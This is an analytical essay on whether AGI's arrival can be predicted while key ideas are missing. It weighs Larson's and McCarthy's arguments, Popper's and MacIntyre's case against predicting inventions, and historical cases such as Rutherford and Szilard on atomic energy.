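# Can the arrival of artificial general intelligence be predicted if new ideas are still missing?

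## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Researchers, companies and forecasting groups publish estimates of when someone will build one. One objection to all of these estimates is that if AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, nobody can say when it will arrive, because nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. Some forecasters answer that technologies have improved along steady trends for decades while the inventions behind them kept changing, so people can predict the result without predicting the inventions.

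Erik Larson, a computer scientist who has worked on language-processing software since 2000, makes the objection in a few pages of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), under the heading "The Folly of Prediction". Citing Dan Gardner's book *Future Babble*, he writes that experts who reason from one grand theory tend to predict worse than people who distrust grand theories. His example of a grand theorist is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who expects human-level AI in 2029. He contrasts Kurzweil with a more cautious expert, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers (programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers). Bengio declined to name a year, saying, "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue."

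Larson argues that no forecast of this kind can be sound, which the poor records of past forecasters can't prove. He relies on an argument of Karl Popper's, as retold by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. The argument is that to predict the wheel you would have to describe it, and describing it would already be inventing it. Larson draws three claims about AGI from it.

Larson says that anyone who predicts a date for AGI assumes that no conceptual innovation is still needed. A conceptual innovation is an advance that requires a new idea rather than more of a known method. He thinks AGI plainly needs one, a "commonsense, generalizing component" that would let a machine understand ordinary language. He adds that nobody knows what this component would look like.

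Larson next says that even the confident forecasters, including Kurzweil, would reject that presupposition. This is plausible, though he quotes nothing from Kurzweil to support it. But Kurzweil can agree that inventions lie ahead and still keep his date, because he holds that the trend will continue through them. Agreeing is a problem for him only if Larson is right that a missing concept makes it impossible to predict a date.

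Larson's last claim is that forecasters usually assume, without saying so, that the successes of narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task, such as playing a game) will scale up to general intelligence. He rejects that assumption because games have fixed rules and a set objective, and a Manhattan street has neither. His claim may describe some forecasters, but it does not apply to those who argue from the falling price of computing or who have only collected the opinions of experts.

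The argument needs both a logical claim, that no one can predict when a new concept will arrive, and a factual claim, that AGI requires a new concept. Larson argues mainly for the logical claim. For the factual one he writes "We all know", and he was writing in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In 2023 he admitted to Moritz that ChatGPT had surprised him, in *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*, an episode of the podcast Scaling Knowledge.

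Larson told the magazine FARSIGHT, in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, that nature produced general intelligence and people should eventually manage it too. The "myth" in his book's title is the belief that AGI is inevitable, as a review in The New Atlantis, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, points out. When he first read Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI, early in his career, he thought "maybe". By 2005 he had decided that it could not happen within twenty years without a major breakthrough that nobody could yet anticipate.

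### John McCarthy's older version

The argument that AI's arrival can't be predicted while ideas are missing is much older than Larson's book. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, made it in a 1974 draft article for general readers. He wrote that human-level programs were not near and that nobody could estimate how far off they were, because the field almost certainly needed conceptual breakthroughs before anyone could work out what programs to write.

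McCarthy's reasoning differs slightly from Popper's and is closer to that of a builder who will not quote for a house until the drawings exist. McCarthy's wording allows that an estimate might become possible after the breakthroughs but before the programs themselves are written.

When people pressed him, McCarthy gave a range, which in early 1987 was between 5 and 500 years. He remarked then that a hundred years had passed between Mendel and the genetic code. His range was the same seventeen years later, when McCarthy (2004) wrote "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." in slides for a talk in March. Perhaps he saw no sign that the field had come closer, or perhaps he only ever meant the numbers as a vivid way of saying that he did not know.

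In the same slides, he answered "Sure" to whether people would ever reach human-level AI, but no to whether more of the same would get them there. He listed three candidates: another thousandfold increase in computer speed, more entries in CYC (a huge hand-written store of common-sense facts), and bigger neural networks. His doubt about the networks has held up least well, since today's leading systems are very large neural networks, though people dispute how much of their success comes from size alone.

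Three years later, McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that most AI researchers believe that new fundamental ideas are needed and that the arrival of artificial general intelligence therefore cannot be predicted. He offered no survey to support this, and he warned at the start of the article that not all its opinions were consensus. He noted that a few people thought enough programs of the existing kind, together with vast databases of facts, would produce it.

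McCarthy also thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". If hardware was sufficient by the late 1970s, a chart of hardware improvement does not show when AGI will come, however regular the trend is. A forecaster who uses such a chart has to hold that McCarthy was wrong, or at least that cheap computing makes the missing ideas easier to find.

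### What would count as arrival

A forecast must describe the event clearly enough that people can agree afterwards on whether it happened. For AGI, the description is nearly always functional, meaning that it specifies what the system does and leaves open how it works. McCarthy described the aim as programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007, at the suggestion of DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Goertzel meant a system that, like a person, can solve general problems and isn't restricted to one domain.

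Larson is uneasy with such descriptions. In the 2023 interview he said that either we have AGI and know how it works, or we don't. But we could have AGI without knowing how it works. McCarthy, who preferred to build AI from explicit logic, accepted in his 2004 slides that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without giving anyone that understanding.

Functional descriptions of AGI vary widely in how much they require, and the choice of one can move a forecast by years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, requires a system to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, has a question about "weakly general AI" that requires a system to pass only a handful of set tests, among them a Turing test (a conversation in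 which a judge tries to tell machine from person), a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. In mid-2026, the institute's median expert forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, while the Metaculus forecast was 2028.

The people answering were also different, so the definitions cannot explain the whole 22-year gap. Metaculus has a second question, about a "first general AI system", for which the forecast was 2032. Both Metaculus questions draw on the site's forecasters, so the gap of about four years between them is probably a fairer measure of the effect of the wording.

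By some definitions, AGI has already arrived. *AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several definitions in circulation. OpenAI's is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, argued that AGI is already here, using a definition that leaves out embodiment, agency and autonomy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls AGI "a marketing term". The post concludes that the definition has become empty. That goes too far for forecasting, since the institute's standard and the Metaculus tests are both definite enough that it is possible to fail them. Still, a predicted year means very little unless the forecast states which definition it uses.

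### New ideas and more of the same

The present argument centres on language models, which are neural networks trained on a great deal of text to assign a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Scaling means improving a known method by giving it more computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding outcomes, such as a won game or a correct answer. Developers used it to build game-playing programs and now also use it to make reasoning models, which are language models that work through long chains of steps before they answer.

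Larson's example of a predictable advance comes from scaling. He told Moritz that anyone who had seen GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could say that a GPT-4.5 would follow, although he added that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had himself warned that text and computers would run out. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025. Scaling is engineering in the sense used here, meaning that the people doing it know what they have to build and roughly what it will take.

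Learning from video is a problem that may need a conceptual innovation. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the method used for text does not work for video. Text is already divided into words, so a model can assign a probability to each likely next word. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and predicting a film pixel by pixel involves too many combinations to handle. Good prediction probably requires some understanding of the scene, and the essay finds no natural way to set up the task. If that is right, someone has to work out what the system should predict, and buying more computers will not solve that problem.

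The border between invention and engineering is not sharp. Moritz mentioned a common reply to Larson, that developers could combine existing technologies, such as a program that had learned to play Minecraft and a language model like GPT-4. He thought the combination would be a new invention and so unpredictable. But if every new combination counts as an invention, hardly anything counts as engineering, and it becomes hard to classify even Larson's GPT-4.5 that way.

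Experts can also be wrong about which idea is missing. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that programs played the board game Go badly because they lacked the mental mechanism for dividing a position into parts, analysing each part and then considering how the parts interact. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, though its designers had not written that mechanism into it. The network may have learned something equivalent, but McCarthy's diagnosis would still have been a poor guide to how the problem was solved.

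### Three meanings of "impossible to predict"

People who say that AGI cannot be predicted may mean any of three things, and the differences decide which forecasts are in trouble.

The mildest version of the claim is that nobody can give an exact date. Seismologists cannot name the day of the next large earthquake on a fault, yet they publish odds for the next thirty years. Someone who denies only exact dates rejects a date forecast, such as Kurzweil's 2029, but not a probability forecast, which assigns some probability to each of many years and some to AGI never arriving.

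A stronger version of the claim is that nobody can give even a well-founded probability that AGI will arrive by a given date. On this view, "10% by 2030" and "50% by 2030" are equally arbitrary, because AI forecasters have no past AGIs to base an estimate on, whereas seismologists have a record of past earthquakes.

The strongest version of the claim is that nobody has any information about the timing. Money spent, tests passed and ideas found would then give no reason to think AGI is nearer or further off than before. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments…*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this. It criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and argues that models cannot anticipate ideas that do not yet exist, because doing so is logically impossible and not just impractical. Yet the post also denies that there is any path from language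 models to superintelligence, which is a claim about ideas nobody has had. Bengio does not hold the strongest version either, since he said that we have no clue but added that human-level AI would not arrive in the next few years.

McCarthy denies that the exact date can be predicted, and by giving a range of 5 to 500 years he comes close to denying a useful probability as well. But McCarthy (2005), in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, gave the eventual achievement of human-level AI as one of his answers, so he gives little or no weight to "never". His remark about Mendel is also a rough kind of forecasting, since it uses how long one scientific advance took as a hint about how long another will take.

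Larson goes further than McCarthy. He said in 2023 that AGI might take 30 years or 300, or never come, and that without the blueprint "you just really can't put a number on it". In his view, anyone who tries is dealing in myth and religion. Taken literally, this rules out probabilities as well as dates, which is hard to reconcile with his 2005 judgement that twenty years was too short. He made that judgement on the condition that no unforeseen breakthrough occurred, but his own argument implies that nobody can predict when one will occur, so it could come next year. If no number for AGI is well founded, neither is a low probability for the near future, so Larson's argument supports "not soon" no better than it supports Kurzweil's date of 2029.

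## The logical argument that a new concept cannot be predicted

Much of Karl Popper's political writing attacks what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws or patterns that allow people to forecast it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). Larson's argument about AGI derives from that attack by way of MacIntyre. The three arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats Popper's may not affect Larson's, and vice versa.

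### Popper's version

Popper set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lists its five steps, which come to this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
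4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, leading to mass starvation. He reasoned from the farming methods of his day and could not know how much food later methods would produce.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper supported this step by arguing that if human knowledge grows, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. He also accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer may predict that a model trained with ten times the computation will make fewer errors, provided the method keeps working as it has. Popper was ruling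 out forecasts of history that are supposed to hold regardless of what people discover in the meantime.

Popper's account of science helps explain why he trusted the second step. He held that no method leads from observations to a new theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, scientists start from a problem and propose a theory that goes beyond existing knowledge, which takes a leap of imagination. If no procedure generates discoveries, nobody can run one early to see what it produces.

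McDonough traces the step to Popper's broader belief that the world is less orderly than it looks. Popper compared orderly systems to clocks and disorderly ones to clouds, and in McDonough's reading societies are mostly like clouds. On this view, forecasts get gradually worse the further ahead they go. Someone might predict the effect of an economic stimulus over the next few years, but not over fifty. But clouds are a poor example for ruling out forecasting altogether, because meteorologists do forecast them, by giving the chance of rain.

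Popper said he had a real proof of the second step elsewhere, and published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 summary that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

The argument is roughly that a computer cannot predict its own future knowledge. Suppose that at noon someone asks a computer to work out exactly what it will know at one o'clock. It has to describe its present state and everything it will do in the next hour, including working out this answer. Each step of the description takes time and changes the state being described, so the computer cannot finish before the hour is up. A bigger computer might predict the first one, but its own future knowledge would still be unpredicted. Popper extended the reasoning to whole societies of predictors who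 exchange their results, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

Popper's proof is a good argument against complete prediction, but people often know that they will learn something without knowing what they will learn. The US Census Bureau expects to know the population of every American county after its 2030 census, though it cannot give the figures today. Popper's proof does not rule out predicting when the Bureau will have them. Someone who says "By 2040 someone will know how to build AGI" is making the same kind of prediction, that a question will be answered by a certain date, without giving the answer. This prediction may still be foolish, because AI researchers have no method of finding a missing idea that compares to the Bureau's method of counting people.

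### Gordon's objection and a related one

The philosopher David Gordon thinks Popper's second step is true only because of how Popper uses words. In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he points out that Popper counts something as future knowledge only if people will have it later and lack it now. This definition implies that nobody has future knowledge now, but not that there will be any. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason would still be true if the whole class got full marks.

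A follower of Popper could reply that Popper never claimed to prove that knowledge would grow. His sentence about tomorrow begins with "if", and his first step, that knowledge shapes history, is a claim of fact that few people would dispute. Gordon does not dispute it either, and says he would bet that the course of history will depend on things nobody knows yet. He objects that Popper promised "strictly logical reasons" and then relied on a fact.

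The complaint is fair, and it matters more for AGI than for history in general. Nearly everyone agrees that people will keep learning things, some of them important, but people disagree about whether AGI requires something nobody knows yet, and no definition of future knowledge can settle that question.

In a 2004 paper, Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of his critics but found a different weakness. He concluded that Popper's argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. One reason to think so is that Popper has to assume new knowledge will go on shaping events as it has in the past, which is a generalisation about the course of history.

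Gordon also distinguishes knowing the whole future from knowing something about it. Even if nobody can foresee every important development, somebody might foresee one of them, such as the end of capitalism. A Popperian will probably answer that an unexpected discovery can always upset a forecast, as better farming upset Malthus's. That seems to me only a reason for doubt, and how strong a reason depends on the forecast.

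### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argued against managers and government experts who base their authority on a claim to predict what people will do. He gave four reasons why human affairs stay unpredictable. The first is that people come up with radically new ideas. The second is that a person who has not made up her mind cannot predict her own choice. An observer might predict it, but he cannot predict his own later choices, and those may change hers. The third is bargaining, in which each side tries to be hard to read and several contests go on at once. In MacIntyre's example, union leaders negotiate a contract while some of them hope for jobs with the employer. The fourth is accident.

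All four affect when AGI might arrive. The timing depends partly on what companies decide to spend and what governments decide to forbid, and most of those decisions have not been made yet. Larson uses only the point about new ideas.

MacIntyre took the example for that point from Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, with some difficulty, about the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then stops in dismay. Nobody can be going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. The reasoning has four steps:

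1. To predict an invention, a person must say what the invention is.
2. If the invention consists essentially of a radically new concept, saying what it is means working out that concept.
3. Anyone who has worked out the concept has already made the invention.
4. So nobody can predict such an invention while it still lies in the future.

The third step fits the wheel better than most inventions, which take more than an idea to build. Physicists have understood the idea of a fusion power station for decades, but no one has built one. MacIntyre allows for this by limiting his claim to inventions in which the concept is essentially the whole achievement. AGI may not be one of these. Even once they had the right idea, people might need years of engineering and a great many computers to build AGI, and they could then estimate that part of the work in the ordinary way.

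MacIntyre wrote "radically new" because merely new concepts are easy to find in old predictions. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before there were aeroplanes, and the myth of Icarus is much older. MacIntyre replies that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two, so a flying machine is a new concept but not a radically new one. He is also concerned only with predictions that have rational grounds. He says Verne had none for expecting aeroplanes, and neither did Mother Shipton, the legendary English prophetess who supposedly foretold them in the sixteenth century.

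This reply makes it harder to use the argument against AGI forecasts. A person who knows what a machine is and what intellectual work is can combine those two concepts too, so by MacIntyre's own test AGI is not a radically new concept. The mechanism that would make the machine work may be radically new. But whoever first told the story of Icarus did not know how an aeroplane works either, and MacIntyre's only objection to such predictions is that they lacked grounds.

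I am not sure that even the wheel passes MacIntyre's test. Stone Age people had seen round things roll, and a wheel is something round that rolls under a load. MacIntyre gives no rule for deciding when a combination of old ideas becomes a radically new one. Moritz had the same difficulty when he wanted to count a combination of existing AI programs as a new invention.

MacIntyre gives another argument in the same chapter, based on mathematical logic instead of the wheel example. He imagines a computer program that predicts which unproved mathematical statements will have proofs within ten years. The program would have to pick out statements that are provable but not yet proved. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no program can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether it is provable. MacIntyre concludes that the forecasting program is logically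 impossible and that the future of mathematics is therefore unpredictable.

That conclusion goes too far. Church's result applies to programs that must give the right answer about every statement. MacIntyre's program has to identify only some of the provable statements, which is easy. It could choose long multiplications that nobody has carried out. For harder statements it could give odds and, like any forecaster, sometimes be wrong.

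### Larson's version

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson quotes the wheel story and moves from it to AGI in a couple of sentences. Written out, his argument also has four steps:

1. Nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept.
2. AGI requires such a concept, the missing commonsense component.
3. If AGI requires something whose arrival nobody can predict, nobody can predict the arrival of AGI.
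4. So nobody can predict when AGI will arrive.

Larson does not defend the second step at that point, but he does in the next part of the book. He thinks AI lacks what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, which means guessing a plausible cause for something surprising. His example is Dupin, the detective in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue". Dupin considers a locked room, gold the killer left behind and a voice no witness can understand, and guesses that the killer was an escaped orangutan. Larson told Moritz that machine learning finds rules in large numbers of past cases, whereas a person can see something for the first time and wonder what caused it.

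Larson may be right that nobody in 2020 knew how to program a computer to guess causes, and whether language models have since learned to do it is an empirical question. But he identifies the missing component by what it does, without knowing how it works. If he can say that a component described this way is missing, somebody else can predict that it will be found, even though neither of them has invented it.

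The third step, which Larson leaves unstated, fails as a general rule, although it sounds obvious. A beginner playing chess against Magnus Carlsen cannot predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does. She can still predict that she will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has used chess in this way to show that people can foresee a result without foreseeing the steps that lead to it.

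The beginner has excellent reason to expect Carlsen to win, because he has spent years beating people far better than she is. A forecaster who expects AI researchers to find whatever ideas they need has weaker grounds. Researchers have solved many problems in AI but have never built AGI, so the forecaster has to argue that their record on smaller problems is a guide to this one. Whether or not that argument is good, it doesn't require a description of the missing idea.

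### What a thing does and how it works

Larson retold the wheel story to Moritz in 2023 with a beginning that MacIntyre's version lacks. He said that at some point somebody must have thought that pulling a sled took too much effort, and that with a wheel fewer people could pull it while the others did something else. He then insisted that nobody can talk "fuzzily" about the wheel before it exists. But his sled-puller could have done so by wishing for something that would let fewer people move the load.

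A Stone Age speaker might predict that "someone will invent the wheel." This prediction contains the concept of a wheel, so MacIntyre's argument applies to it. The speaker could instead predict that "someone will find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four," which uses only concepts the speaker already has: people, loads and numbers. A wheel would make this second prediction come true, but so would a tame ox, or a raft if a river flowed in the right direction.

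Most definitions of AGI are functional, like the prediction about the load. A person can predict that a machine will outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is OpenAI's standard, without having built such a machine. Gordon's article in Mises Wire mentions people who similarly predicted television early in the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set. Larson can restore the paradox only by including knowledge of how AGI works in the definition of "AGI", and few of the forecasters he criticises use the term that way.

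A defender of MacIntyre can accept all this and still ask why the Stone Age speaker said ten years rather than a thousand. Someone who knows how a device will work can list its parts, see which are missing and estimate the effort. Someone who knows only what it should do can't make that list, and may not even know whether the device is possible. People described perpetual-motion machines clearly by their function, and Larson recalls that many of the best minds of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries pursued them before thermodynamics ruled them out. AGI differs in that human brains show general intelligence can exist, but they don't show how long people will take to match it.

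The speaker could offer other kinds of reasons, however. Perhaps the load that one person can move has doubled in each of the last five generations, everyone in the valley has started working on the problem, or three similar problems each took about ten years to solve. None of these reasons contains the concept of a wheel. Each is only as good as the case that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way, and a critic can attack that case. But the critic would then be disputing evidence, and could no longer say that the speaker had contradicted himself.

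The difference between function and mechanism also bears on Larson's claim about self-improving machines. Citing the mathematician John von Neumann, he told Moritz that a machine could design a better version of itself only if it already contained the blueprint, unless it worked purely at random. He connected this with the wheel, saying that "you either have the blueprint or you don't". The exception for randomness is bigger than he suggests. A program can change itself at random, test each changed version and keep the ones that do better. This requires a test of what counts as better, which is a functional description, but no blueprint. Natural selection produced human brains in much this way. Von Neumann himself suggested, in his lectures on self-reproducing machines, that a sufficiently complex machine could build one more complex than itself.

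### Probabilities

Adding a probability to a consistent functional prediction does not make it contradictory. "There is a 30% chance that a machine will do this work by 2040" describes the same event as "a machine will do this work by 2040." It is harder to say whether the 30% means anything.

Larson mentions Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as a limit on prediction that turned out to be fruitful. Quantum physics also gives reliable odds for events whose exact timing nobody can predict, and seismologists try to do the same for earthquakes. Physicists have a theory of how often radioactive atoms decay, and they have checked it on enormous numbers of atoms. Nobody has an equally good theory of when people have ideas.

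MacIntyre was more open to estimating odds than Larson is. He accepted that researchers, in work going back to Francis Galton, had explained how often some types of discovery occur in a given period. He also reported, but set aside, Machiavelli's idea that people might be able to measure how much luck affects human affairs. MacIntyre did not rule out using a count of past breakthroughs to estimate the yearly chance of another one (a hazard rate). But the forecaster still has to decide which past breakthroughs were about as hard as the missing one, which is difficult because nobody has had the missing idea yet.

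The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, takes a stricter view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he distinguishes a prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from a prophecy, which is about something nobody can know yet. He counts most claims about the fate of civilisation as prophecies, including those stated as probabilities. A Russian roulette player can calculate the odds because he knows how many chambers the gun has and how many hold bullets. Deutsch argues that nobody knows even the possible outcomes for civilisation, because they depend on knowledge that people have yet to create.

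This argument is persuasive about civilisation, but a well-defined question about AGI is narrower. Either some system passes a stated test by 2040 or none does, and we can know that without foreseeing every possible future. The forecaster still has nothing like the chambers to count. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of confidence, reply that people can have such confidence without counting anything, as when they bet on an election. A follower of Deutsch will say that the probability then describes only the bettor's state of mind, not AI.

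I think the way to make progress here is to look at forecasters' track records. Suppose that forecasters have answered many questions whose outcomes depended on discoveries, and that the events they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. Their numbers would then contain information, and it would be wrong to call them arbitrary, whether or not the forecasters could explain them well. This would not show that they could do the same for AGI, which may be harder to forecast than anything they had tried before.

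A similar dispute arose in 2020 over strong longtermism, the view that the most important effects of what people do now are those on the far future. Longtermists typically weigh possible futures by how good and how probable they are. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, drew on Popper and Deutsch to object that nobody can know these probabilities, because the future depends on knowledge that does not exist yet. He also argued that there are infinitely many possible futures and so no meaningful way to divide the probability among them.

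Defenders of longtermism objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that Masrani's argument would also rule out assigning probabilities to events next year, since new knowledge could affect those too. They pointed out that people routinely use such probabilities when they buy insurance or plan a budget. Masrani replied that short-range estimates can draw on data, unlike estimates about the far future.

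His point about infinity does not work. A dart thrown at random can land on any of infinitely many points on the board but still has an even chance of landing in the left half. The point about data is much better, but it makes predictability a matter of degree. AGI forecasts usually look decades ahead, not millions of years, and there is some data on the progress of AI. How well Masrani's answer protects these forecasts depends on how good that data is.

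Popper's standard for science favours forecasts that name a date, because they can be refuted, though a forecast can be refutable without being well founded. He admired Einstein for predicting that light would bend near massive bodies, since observers could have shown him to be wrong, and he criticised Marxists for adjusting their theory whenever its predictions failed. "AGI by the end of 2029" can be refuted, provided the forecaster says what will count as AGI. McCarthy's "5 to 500 years" covers such a wide range that it could hardly be refuted. A single forecast of a 30% chance is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with the event happening or not, so a critic needs a long series of such forecasts to judge the forecaster.

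### Confident claims that AGI is far off

Malthus went wrong by assuming that nobody would find much better ways to grow food, and people who are sure that AGI is a long way off could be making a similar mistake. Someone who says that AGI will not arrive for fifty years has to assume either that nobody will have the missing idea soon or that people will need decades to make use of it. Larson's own argument rules out the first assumption. A similar assumption failed badly in 1933, when Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction a day after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as moonshine.

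The assumption about decades of further work is more promising, at least for short periods. When Yoshua Bengio said that human-level AI would not arrive in the next few years, he could have argued that even an idea someone had the next morning would take years to become a working system. This argument requires knowing only how long new ideas in computing usually take to develop. It is a sensible defence of his claim, but it would give little support to a claim that human-level AI will not arrive in the next fifty years. It also fails if the missing idea is a better way of programming existing machines, which is how McCarthy saw the problem.

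Deutsch applies this reasoning to early and late predictions more evenly than most. In a 2012 Aeon essay, "Creative Blocks", he gave no date for AGI. He argued that the field had made no progress towards it because it lacked the right philosophy of how people create knowledge. But he agreed with the optimists that a single idea might be all that was missing, and added that it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

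Larson's second step, that AGI needs a new concept, has a similar problem, because it is a claim about how a machine that nobody has built would have to work. People can sometimes know that their present tools are inadequate without knowing what would work. Mathematicians have proved that a compass and an unmarked straightedge cannot divide every angle into three equal parts. Larson has no such proof about neural networks, only a judgement that they cannot guess causes as people do, and by 2023, after ChatGPT, he was telling Moritz "never say never".

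## What was forecast before earlier inventions

In the early twentieth century, physicists who thought about atomic energy were in much the same position Larson describes for AGI. They could describe what they wanted, but they knew nobody had the idea needed to achieve it.

### Rutherford and Szilard

They had good reason to think the energy was there, because radium gives off an enormous amount of it over thousands of years, though too slowly to be useful. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Ernest Rutherford, who worked out in 1911 that atoms have a nucleus, feared that somebody might release the energy before people had learned to live in peace. But *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes him as unsure that people could control atomic energy well enough to push a button instead of working for a living.

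On 11 September 1933 Rutherford gave the talk that made him a standard example of a mistaken expert. *Nature* reported that he called hopes of getting power from atomic transmutation "the merest moonshine". He sounds more cautious in a longer version from a Canadian newspaper, which Wikiquote's *Ernest Rutherford* page reproduces. There he called bombarding atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said the knowledge might some day have practical value, though there was no sign of it yet.

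Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at his laboratory in Cambridge, had recently split atoms by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so most of the protons cause no reaction and the machine uses far more energy than it releases. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, compares getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. The post also cites a study by the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew well what the atom might one day provide and had privately advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on the subject. If Jenkin is right, the "moonshine" remark is weak evidence of what Rutherford privately expected.

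Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the talk in *The Times*. He thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could release four, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard's idea is usually dated to 12 September, the day after the talk, as in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, but the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October.

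Szilard had worked out the nuclear chain reaction, but he did not know which element would sustain one, or whether any would. He could describe the fuel only by what it had to do. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium, which gave him the answer. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts five years from Szilard's idea to the discovery of fission, nine to the first self-sustaining reaction and twelve to the bomb.

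Even after fission was discovered, experts were unsure whether a chain reaction was possible. Early in 1939, Szilard's colleague Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, about the possibility. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then, when Rabi pressed him, put the chance at 10%. Fermi's team produced the first chain reaction in December 1942. His estimate may still have been reasonable, because when he gave it nobody had measured whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons.

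### What Wells got right

H. G. Wells predicted atomic energy and atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (Wells 1914), twenty years before Szilard's idea. He acknowledged in the novel that long passages came from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford. Wells learned from Soddy that the energy existed and imagined that someone would find a way to release it faster, but he did not know how. His crude bombs go on exploding for days and work nothing like a fission bomb.

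In the novel, a scientist called Holsten learns how to make heavy elements radioactive in 1933. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced the first artificial radioactivity in early 1934, though in light elements. Atomic engines enter industry in the novel in 1953, and the Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to the grid in 1954. Countries in the novel fight a war with atomic bombs in 1956, whereas the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945.

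Two of the three dates are very close, but Wells had little basis for any of them. In a preface, he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that he put events late partly to avoid shocking sceptical readers. He also delayed the war to give his chemist time to make the discovery. He had been similarly cautious in an earlier book, where he predicted military aeroplanes about twenty years too late.

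Wells had better grounds for forecasting that somebody would release atomic energy. He correctly described what the invention would do before anyone knew how it would work. Szilard had read the novel in 1932. The two close dates were probably luck, and a critic who accepts the rest of the forecast can fairly ignore them.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

By his own account, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew their own powered airplane in December 1903. Wilbur told the Aéro-Club de France in 1908 that the mistake had made him distrust his own forecasts and avoid predictions ever since.

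Wright was recalling a remark he had made after a disappointing season with a glider, so it may have reflected his mood more than a considered estimate. But he knew as much about the problem as anyone alive. By 1901 he and Orville already had their method of controlling an aircraft by twisting its wings. That winter they built a wind tunnel and found the published figures for lift unreliable. They then needed mostly better measurements and a good propeller, and he had no way to know how quickly they would get them.

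### How writers on AI use these cases

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard in *Human Compatible* (2019). He agrees with Larson that AGI needs conceptual breakthroughs and that nobody can say when they will come. But he concludes that betting against human ingenuity would be unwise, since a breakthrough may come the day after an expert rules it out.

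Eliezer Yudkowsky cited Wright and Fermi in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", to argue that an invention can seem decades away to the people building it until shortly before they succeed. If so, AI researchers' impression that AGI is far off would be weak evidence that it really is far off.

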